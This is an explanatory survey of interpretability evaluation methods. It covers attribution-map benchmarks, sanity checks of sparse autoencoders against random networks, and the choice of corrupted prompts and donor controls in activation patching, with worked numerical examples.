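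Retraining can also give a good map a poor score. If the deleted pixels form the silhouette of a dog, the new network can learn to recognise the silhouette. Hooker and colleagues point out that the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain.

### The choice of reference input

Deletion and Insertion need less computation and keep the original network. Deletion replaces the highest-scoring parts of an image first and tracks how quickly the predicted class loses probability. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scoring parts first. Both need a reference input to stand for missing pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* starts Insertion from either zeros or a blurred copy of the image. It also rescales the curves before comparing models, since some models are more confident than others.

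In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed Deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, using the same ResNet-50. Changing the reference input changed the ranking of the methods considerably. They show that this can happen even in a model that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose such a model has two pixels, with brightness 4 and 1 and weights 1 and 2. Setting the first pixel to zero changes the output by 4, and setting the second to zero changes it by 2. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 0.5 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. Switching the reference from zero to noise therefore reverses which pixel matters more. In general, the zero reference favours methods that multiply the weight by the input, such as gradient times input and integrated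 gradients. Noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which depend only on the weight.

Insertion rankings were much more stable, but because of a flaw in the metric. 80% of the Insertion score came from images unlike the network's training data, so it mostly rewarded methods that quickly made the picture look normal again. For Deletion, 80% came from images that still resembled the training data.

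None of the usual reference inputs both removed the information and kept the images realistic. With most of them, the network confidently classified even an image that contained only the reference. Picard and colleagues therefore generate a reference image for each network that produces zeros in its second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off between removal and realism but doesn't eliminate it. Comparing a method with a random ranking scored using the same reference would show whether the method beats chance, but not which reference is right.

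### Irrelevant in what sense?

The tests also disagree because they measure different things. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of the claim that a feature has no importance. Suppose two identical barometers, A and B, hang side by side, and a network predicts rain from A's reading alone.

| Kind of irrelevance | A feature is irrelevant if | A | B |
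|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The network's output doesn't depend on it | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Marginal statistical | It has no statistical connection with the outcome | Relevant | Relevant |
| Conditional statistical | It adds no information to the other features | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Risk-based | The best possible predictor does as well without it | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Causal | Changing it would not change the outcome | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

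The last row says "irrelevant" for both because moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather.

Suppose a network uses only input A, although input B would let it predict just as well. A gradient concerns functional relevance, so it correctly gives A a score and B none. Remove-and-retrain is closer to the risk-based question. If a researcher deletes A and trains a new network, that network will learn to use B and predict just as well, so the benchmark will count A as unimportant. The failures in Hooker and colleagues' benchmark therefore do not prove that the maps misdescribe the networks. Raskutti and colleagues advise against comparing methods in a benchmark unless they target the same kind of irrelevance.

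A zero gradient supports only the weakest functional claim, that a tiny change to this particular input would have no effect. A larger change could still have an effect, because it could switch on a ReLU unit that was off and so passed on no gradient.

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, turn the functional question into a statistical test of individual features. They replace part of an input with plausible but uninformative content, such as a region of a photograph filled in by a generative model, and run the network again. Repeating this many times gives a permutation p-value, with the replacements used in place of shuffled labels. They correct for the number of features tested by limiting the expected share of false positives among the features they report.

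They argue that conditional independence would be the wrong null hypothesis here. A test of conditional independence checks whether a feature adds information about the label. If the researcher replaces the label with the network's output, the test would reject the null hypothesis every time, because almost any change to a feature alters the output at least slightly.

Running a generative model thousands of times for every feature is too slow for large networks, so Burns and colleagues also offer a version with one replacement per feature. This faster version's guarantee is strict only if the features are independent, and neighbouring parts of a photograph are not independent.

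In one photograph of two impalas, the attribution method LIME selected the animal on the left. Replacing that animal lowered the probability of "impala" only from 0.904 to 0.898, while replacing the one on the right, which the one-replacement test had selected, lowered it to 0.307. This check applies directly to the network and picture being studied, but its result depends on what replaces the animal. If the generative model had filled the gap with another antelope, the animal on the right might have looked unimportant too.

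## Do sparse autoencoders look just as good on random networks?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break a network's activations into parts that people can name. On several standard measures, SAEs trained on random networks score about as well as SAEs trained on real language models. This could mean that SAEs find nothing real, or only that the measures are too easy to satisfy.

### How researchers train and score an SAE

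SAEs are based on an idea called superposition. A layer with 2,000 numbers could represent many thousands of features, such as "this is French" or "this is a surname", if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and only a few features are present at any one token. An SAE is a small network trained to find those directions. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, it turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, and then turns z back into an approximation of x:

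z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the activation of one latent, and f is a function such as ReLU that sets many of them to zero. The encoder (the first line) determines when each latent is active. The decoder (the second line) gives each latent a fixed vector, and x̂ is the sum of the active latents' vectors, weighted by their activations, plus a constant. Training tries to minimise

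loss = average of (squared distance between x and x̂ + λ × sum of the latents' activations)

A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Some designs limit the number directly. TopK keeps the k most active latents for each token, and BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of tokens. The loss doesn't depend on what a latent means or on whether the network uses it.

The usual measure of how well the SAE rebuilds the activations is

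explained variance = 1 − (average squared distance between x and x̂) / (average squared distance between x and the mean activation)

If the activations have an average squared distance of 50 from their mean, and the reconstructions miss by 10, the explained variance is 80%.

An SAE can have over 100,000 latents, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers have a language model do it:

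1. They collect the passages in which a latent is most active.
2. A language model reads these passages and writes a short explanation, such as "words about deadlines".
3. A language model then gets the explanation and a mix of passages, and predicts where the latent is active. In "detection" scoring, it picks out the passages that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", each passage has some tokens marked, and it judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent.
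4. The researchers compare the predictions with the latent's real activations, for example using AUROC.

The score tests whether someone can predict the latent's activations from the text. A latent that is active on every occurrence of "tasks" and nowhere else could get a perfect score, even though a random network also preserves the identity of each token.

### Pythia with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

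| Version | Layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, matched in scale to the trained weights | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings included | Random, matched in scale to the trained weights | Random, but the same each time a token occurs |
| Step 0 | This model's weights before training | This model's embeddings before training |
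| Noise control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

The SAEs had 64 latents for every number in the activation vector, with 32 active at a time. For each SAE, the team sampled 100 latents and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score explanations of them.

On the largest model, the average fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions, and often far lower for the noise control. Repeating some of the experiments with SAEs trained on ten times as many tokens (one billion) gave similar results.

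Scoring closer to the trained network than to the noise control is weak evidence of similarity, because the noise control breaks the connection between the text and the activations and should score near chance. The samples are also small. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.15, a difference of less than about 0.04 between two averages of 100 latents could easily be due to chance. The scores are therefore similar but not necessarily equal.

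The gap was larger in small models. Heap and colleagues call the scores of the randomised versions of Pythia-70M relatively low, but also stress how similar the curves are. They suggest that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to explain. The SAE for Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, while the SAE for the largest model has 262,144.

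Their own tests count against this suggestion. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only 4,096 latents, four of them active at a time, got about the same interpretability scores as SAEs with 131,072, even though they reconstructed the activations clearly worse. The score does detect some failures, though. It fell sharply in the later layers when the team trained SAEs on only a million tokens.

Another common measure is how much worse the network predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. It can't be used for this comparison, because a random network predicts badly with either, however good the SAE is.

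### Latents tied to a single token

Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ even where the scores did not. To check, they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, its token entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

The team calculated this from the passages that activated the latent most strongly. Here are two made-up latents:

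| Share of the latent's activation | Entropy |
|---|---|
| "tasks" 100% | 0 bits |
| "growth" 50%, "trade" 25%, "investment" 25% | 1.5 bits |

In the trained models, average entropy rose with depth, so latents in later layers were less tied to particular tokens. In the randomised models, average entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The paper lists nine sample latents from randomised versions of the largest model. In the passages shown, each is active on only one token, such as "trainers", "Stark" or "tasks".

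High entropy alone doesn't make a latent abstract. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents responded to noise unrelated to the tokens. Entropy is more useful when considered together with interpretability. In the randomised versions of the largest model, latents that were active on more tokens tended to have worse explanations, but the trained model had some latents that were active on many different tokens and still had good explanations. These latents are hard to detect from the average score because many others respond to single tokens.

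A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* suggested that the scores are probably similar because explanations like "activates on this token" are the easiest to write and test. As a counterexample, the commenter mentioned a latent from a trained network that responds to a token's position, and claimed that no SAE would find such a latent in a random network. This claim is less convincing, because some random networks also pass on information about position.

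The language model that wrote the explanations often missed the simple rule. It described the "Stark" latent as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something, and the "small" latent as firing on adjectives of size. If it had named the token instead, the randomised networks might have scored even higher.

### Does a random network preserve sparse structure or create it?

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for why SAEs work so well on random networks. One is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose an input vector combines three features, with directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ and amounts z₁, z₂ and z₃. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

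W(z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃) = z₁(Wf₁) + z₂(Wf₂) + z₃(Wf₃)

The multiplication changes each feature's direction but not how active the feature is. If only a few features were active before the multiplication, only a few are active afterwards, and an SAE can be trained to find their new directions.

The other explanation is that random layers make their inputs look sparser than they are. To test this, the team generated vectors of 256 numbers from 512 known features, with about five active at a time, and passed them through a small random network with one hidden layer. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. They measured how many latents an SAE needed to reach a given explained variance.

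Before the data passed through the random network, SAEs needed far less latent activity to describe the structured data than the noise. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, because the noise had become almost as easy to describe sparsely as the structured data. Ready-made word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. These results support the idea that random layers create some sparsity, but the test network was far simpler than a transformer. The team did not determine which explanation matters more.

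Sparsity created by the random network could explain good reconstructions, but it isn't enough to explain good interpretability scores, because a latent's activations must also match something in the text. Random embeddings can provide that match, since each token has its own embedding, which stays the same wherever the token appears. The input is also sparse, even when the embeddings contain no meaning, because only one token occurs at each position. In the noise control, a token's embedding doesn't stay the same, which would explain why the interpretability scores are near chance.

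### One-layer models and board games

Earlier experiments found clearer differences between trained and random networks. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* quotes a 2023 experiment on a one-layer transformer. The SAE for the random version found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature". Others were active in recognisable contexts, such as computer code, but at seemingly arbitrary points, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. According to Heap and colleagues, automatic scores also separated the trained and random versions well. This fits their own finding that the gap is larger in small models. They also found the same kind of single-token latents in Pythia.

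Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. A good SAE might be expected to find facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on F3", so the researchers could score latents against the real position rather than rely on a language model's explanations. SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in the trained chess models than in random ones.

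Heap and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. They argue that meaningful concepts in language tend to be rare, so looking for sparse structure also finds them. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare.

The measure itself could also explain the difference. A move to F3 early in the transcript doesn't show whether a knight is there now, because the knight may since have moved or been captured. So a latent tied to one token would do badly on this measure, but it can do very well on an automatic explanation score. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could score SAEs on language models against facts that can't be read from any single token, such as who is speaking in a dialogue.

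### Randomising the SAE instead of the network

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent keeps a random decoder vector, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each latent responds to, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
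- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors can move during training, but their cosine similarity to their random starting vectors must stay at 0.8 or above.

The team tested these on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with four measures: explained variance, automatic explanations, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing finds the latents most closely related to a concept and trains a probe on them alone. An example of causal editing is swapping latents between "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checking whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the intended change) but still says that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages success at making the intended change and at leaving other facts alone.

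The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active on average. Guessing would score 0.5 on the probing tasks.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
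| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Automatic explanations had an average accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, because no single baseline in the table matches them on every measure. The paper's headline comparison uses the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for explanations and editing. Across all their tests with three random seeds, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, the tests could also have missed real differences in the remaining comparisons.

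The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, so the SAE can still learn a lot about individual features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder's vectors have practically no chance of matching a given feature's direction, but a vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to almost any direction the training favours. Two random vectors of 2,304 numbers, the length used here, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the team raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which limits the similarity to a favoured direction to about 0.3, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and one-latent probing from 0.659 to 0.637.

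Automatic explanations depend on when a latent is active, so the frozen encoder is the stricter control for them. Explanation scores drop sharply under this control, which suggests that training the encoder matters. The probing result is more damaging to the case for SAEs, because a single latent from the frozen encoder scores 0.638 even though what each latent responds to was set at random. Picking the best of 73,728 latents could explain much of that score, and the fully trained SAE has the same advantage.

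The editing scores on the other two layers tested are weak evidence about the quality of any of the SAEs. An edit with no effect would score about 0.5, because it fails to make the intended change but leaves every other fact alone. All the scores for layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B are between 0.48 and 0.54. One frozen SAE on Llama had an explained variance of zero and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

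### Weak measures or SAEs that find nothing?

If SAEs score similarly on trained and random networks, that is a reason to doubt the scores, but it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. Similarly, if students who never took a course pass its exam as often as those who did, the exam is a poor test of what the course taught, but the students who took it may still have learned something.

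Both research teams draw this more limited conclusion. Heap and colleagues wrote in the title of an earlier version that SAEs "can interpret randomly initialized transformers", but the title of their January 2026 revision is about the metrics. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". In a comment quoted in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, Leo Gao, who has published on scaling SAEs, also blamed the evaluation methods for the Pythia results. He expected latents from random networks to be much worse on closer inspection.

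Chanin's separate audit of SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE tests, supports the criticism of the measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that two of SAEBench's measures should not be used at their standard settings. The others varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE, and were worse at distinguishing better SAEs from worse ones, than researchers had assumed. Even the most reliable, a version of sparse probing, was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design.

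Other evidence points to a problem with SAEs themselves. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Under the paper's formula for feature frequency, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, so these three SAEs captured a larger share of the activity than of the features. They still missed nearly all the rare features, which may include the ones a researcher is looking for.

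Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether an SAE improves on the units the network already has. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, they compared SAEs with the units inside a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The table shows the average automatic explanation scores for one middle layer of each model.

| What the researchers explained | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
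|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, trained network | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Ten most active units per token, trained network | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| All units, trained network | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| All units, random network | 0.679 | 0.656 |

On Gemma, the SAE scores 0.103 higher than the random network, but the difference falls to 0.031 when the trained and random networks are analysed in the same way, using all units in each. Keeping only the ten most active units raised the trained network's score by twice that amount, and it might raise the random network's score too. On Llama, the difference using all units is larger, at 0.095, so automatic scores can sometimes detect the effects of training even in a large model.

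## Which altered prompt should a patching experiment use?

Activation patching has a built-in control because it compares a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, with a corrupted prompt, which doesn't. It finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Researchers need a second control because a patch can change the answer simply by disturbing the network.

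### One experiment, step by step

A common test sentence is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". The experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the model on this clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is now "John".
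3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the value saved in step 1. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "John" back towards "Mary".
5. Repeat this for every head.

The usual measure uses logits, the scores a model gives to all possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

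logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The second formula compares the logit differences of the three runs. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted | 12.0 | 15.0 | −3.0 |
| Patched | 12.4 | 13.0 | −0.6 |

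In the clean run, the logit difference is 3, so "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John". The difference is −3 in the corrupted run and −0.6 after the patch, so the patch restores (−0.6 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 40% of the gap between the two runs. The shares of different heads don't have to add up to 100%, and a head that lowers the logit difference has a negative share.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures because effects shared equally by both names cancel out. For example, a head that makes every name more likely raises both logits by the same amount, so the difference stays the same.

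The experiment can also run in reverse, patching corrupted activations into the clean run, and the results can differ. Suppose the answer requires two heads to work together. Restoring one head doesn't recover the answer because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one in the clean run breaks the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer and corrupting one has no effect. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run therefore tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary.

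### What each change can reveal

The table shows six ways to corrupt the sentence. The first four follow examples by Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Change | Example | What stays the same | What changes | Would a model normally meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new name | John and Alice … John | Which position holds the answer | The name to predict | Yes |
| The other name repeats | John and Mary … Mary | The two names and their order | The answer and its position | Yes |
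| The names trade places throughout | Mary and John … Mary | Which position holds the answer | The name to predict | Yes |
| No name repeats | John and Mary … Alice | The first half and the grammar | The repetition that ruled out "John" | Yes, but it has no single right answer |
| Scrambled word order | milk and to John the … | The words | Grammar, positions and who did what | No |
| Noise added to the second "John" | John and Mary … (noise) | All the other words | The identity of that word, and the fact that it is a name | No |

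If only a name changes, patching finds components that carry the name but misses those that carry only the answer's position. Scrambling the word order changes so much that a successful patch could have restored almost anything. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when searching for components. They recommend checking a proposed circuit on a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

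*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows that this choice changes which attention heads patching detects in GPT-2 small. Earlier research had identified a circuit for this task, including three "name mover" heads that copy a name into the answer and four "S-inhibition" heads that steer them away from the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they swapped the second "John" for "Mary", patching detected three of the S-inhibition heads but only one name mover. When they replaced the first two names with random ones, it detected all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads. The second result makes sense because "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted prompt, so only heads that carry the name can restore it.

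### Noise or another word?

Replacing a word requires a suitable alternative with the same number of tokens. Adding random noise to the word's embedding removes that requirement. Meng and colleagues used noise in a 2022 study of how language models recall facts, and concluded that factual recall depends on the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject.

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They either swapped the subjects or added noise with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings, and restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with swapped subjects. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the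 peaks with noise were two to five times as high as those with swapped subjects.

"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" suggests that noise may disrupt the model's normal workings, and tests this on the John and Mary task. In clean runs, the name movers gave an average of 58% of their attention to the correct name. When another name replaced the second "John", they followed the same pattern with the names reversed. With noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a replacement (a share of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49).

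Noise also removes more information than a replacement does, which could explain part of the gap in factual recall. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji are both landmarks, so swapping them identifies only the layers that process which landmark the prompt names. Noise may also remove the information that the prompt names a landmark, and layers that detect this could contribute to the higher peak. Replacing the landmark with an ordinary word of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

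Noise doesn't always exaggerate the effect. For addition and subtraction problems on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same peaks.

Zhang and Nanda also tested prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 45. They describe the heads found by the two methods as mostly different. But in their table, each method detects five helpful heads when the metric is the logit difference, and three of the five are the same.

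They recommend using noise only when no suitable replacement words exist. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the result is highly sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, so patching has nothing to restore.

### Probabilities and groups of layers

Measuring the probability of "Mary" instead of the logit difference can hide heads that work against the right answer. After Zhang and Nanda swapped the second "John" for "Mary", the model gave "Mary", the original answer, an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Patching one head known to work against the right answer lowered it by 0.022, less than the detection threshold of about 0.027. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such floor, did reveal the head.

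The choice of measure also affected where factual recall seemed to take place. With swapped subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability but the middle tokens did by logit difference.

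Patching several layers at once can make a weak result look strong. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts with noise and measured probability, as in the original study. When they restored 3, 5 or 10 layers together, the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. Single layers showed only a weak peak. The layers may perform one calculation together, or the joint patch may stop corrupted information from passing through them. Either way, the result applies to the whole group, so attributing it to the middle layer would be wrong.

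### Shuffling the answers in few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", gives the model some solved examples before the question. To find where a model represents the task itself, researchers can shuffle the answers, for example "hot → small, big → cold, clean →". The format and vocabulary stay the same, but the examples no longer show that the task is to find opposites.

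Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used such prompts to search for heads that carry the task:

1. They ran the model on many prompts with correct examples and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They ran it on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
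3. They averaged this rise over many tasks and prompts and selected the heads with the largest effects, which for GPT-J meant 10 of 448.
4. For each task, they added up the average outputs of these heads. They call the sum a function vector.

They then added the function vector to the model's activations about a third of the way through its layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French.

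| Model | Shuffled answers: before | Shuffled answers: after | No examples: before | No examples: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test included only questions that the model could answer after ten correct examples, so accuracy on clean prompts was 100% by design. In GPT-J, the function vector added about 52 points both on prompts with shuffled answers and on prompts without examples. This restored 85% of the lost accuracy with shuffled answers but 55% without examples, because the shuffled prompts started from a much higher accuracy. The share of accuracy restored is therefore not directly comparable between different corrupted prompts.

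The high starting accuracy also shows that shuffling leaves a lot of information in the prompt. A model given several French answers can predict that the next one should be French too. Shuffled answers are therefore a good control for format and vocabulary, which a prompt without examples doesn't control for. Success on shuffled prompts suggests that the function vector carries more than format and vocabulary.

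*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) separated these kinds of information in Gemma-2 2B. In a capitalisation task, disrupting the connection between inputs and answers made the model give wrong answers that still began with a capital letter. Disrupting the kind of answer shown in the examples made it give other kinds of words. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) changes the inputs instead, for example to "house → cold, eagle → small". This also removes a clue that survives shuffling, because "house" and "eagle" have no obvious opposites.

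Researchers still use the shuffled-answer procedure, for example in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), but the set of heads it finds may be less general than it appeared in GPT-J. *Steering off Course* (2025) confirmed that a few heads matter across many tasks in GPT-J, but in Llama-3.1 8B the important heads varied by task. Averaging over tasks could therefore hide some of them.

### Patching from a different donor

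The prompt that supplies an activation is the donor, and the prompt that receives it is the recipient. A clean donor can raise the logit difference without carrying any useful information. In the invented example, the corrupted run favours "John" by 3. A patch that erased the model's preference between the two names would bring the difference to zero, closing 50% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately. The patch in the example raised "Mary" by only 0.4 and lowered "John" by 2.0, so most of its effect could come from disrupting the computation that favoured "John".

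A donor control repeats the patch with an activation from another prompt, using the same head and a matching position. These numbers are also invented:

| Donor | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 12.4 | 13.0 | −0.6 | 40% |
| Same format: "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a bottle of milk to" | 12.0 | 13.2 | −1.2 | 30% |
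| Unrelated: "The museum opens at nine on" | 11.6 | 13.1 | −1.5 | 25% |

Subtracting the effect of the unrelated donor reduces the result from 40% to 15%. Subtracting the effect of the same-format donor leaves 10%. A real experiment would average over many donors, since a single donor could have an unusual effect.

Which donor to subtract depends on the claim. The same-format donor is the right control for the claim that the head carries the name "Mary", because it shares everything but the names. If the claim is that the head carries the answer's position, the same-format donor carries that information too, so subtracting it would remove the effect the researcher is looking for. A better control would be "Alice and Bob … Bob", where the answer is in the other position.

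Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found a patching effect that disappeared entirely when compared with a control. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a group of five heads damaged the model's ability to add and subtract clock times. Restoring the leading head's own activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then copied this head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. A control donor prompt, which asked for the same calculation as the recipient in a different form, raised it by 1.338. The addition prompt therefore raised it by 0.129 less than the control did, so the experiment gives no evidence that the head carries the instruction to add.

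Quirke ran the full set of donor controls on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and none showed a clean transfer. The study gives no confidence intervals for these head-level results. Its test on a known function vector succeeded, but the prompt left the task open, so there was no conflicting instruction to override. The failures may therefore partly reflect a weak test.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) changes the donor prompts to test whether certain attention heads carry an abstract rule. The prompts contain three-word patterns that follow a rule, such as the third word repeating the first. Wessel copied head activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one, then repeated this using donors with the same rule but entirely different words. For the heads thought to carry the rule, both sets of donors raised Llama 3.1-8B's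 accuracy to 83%. The new donors produced 69% of the original effect in Gemma 2-2B and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. The part of the effect that survives the change is evidence of an abstract rule, and the rest seems to depend on the particular words.

Other recent studies also compare donors:

- Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, studied maths problems wrapped in misleading text. With puzzle-style wrappers, an activation from the clean version of the problem restored the right answer in 47% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 39% for Llama3-8B. But its advantage over a donor made of random numbers was no larger than a margin Tai had set in advance.
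- *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) patched prompts that override a word's usual meaning. Donors for the same word restored a share close to or above 1 in every model. Donors for different words had a negative average effect, and even the best of them did worse than the matching donor.
- *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) varies the recipient instead. A donor that states a constraint must change the model's decision when the constraint applies, and have little effect on a prompt from which the researchers removed it.

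Subtracting the same score from two quantities can make them correlate even when they are unrelated. If three scores are independent and have equal variance, subtracting one from the other two produces differences with a correlation of 0.5. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) examined whether patched outputs follow the donor, and its first method failed a permutation control because it subtracted the same recipient score from both quantities it compared. The researchers switched to a regression that estimates the influence of donor and recipient separately. Subtracting one donor's effect from another's, as in the worked example, avoids this problem because the recipient's score cancels out.

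### Do other prompts give the same circuit?

Even with a good corrupted prompt, a result may not hold for other sentences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates led to different circuits in Pythia-160M on three tasks. In a GPT-2 example about choosing a singular or plural verb, patching the circuit found for one sentence moved the answer slightly in the intended direction (0.072), while patching a circuit found for another sentence moved it in the opposite direction (−0.224). This is one selected pair, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

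*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, specifies the altered version of every prompt in advance, because that version largely defines the task. This makes methods comparable, but the results apply only to the chosen prompts.

Extracted circuits can differ even when the model works the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy sequences of tokens, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, but they generally worked on each other's tokens too. Except in the smallest model, the connections shared across most frequency groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

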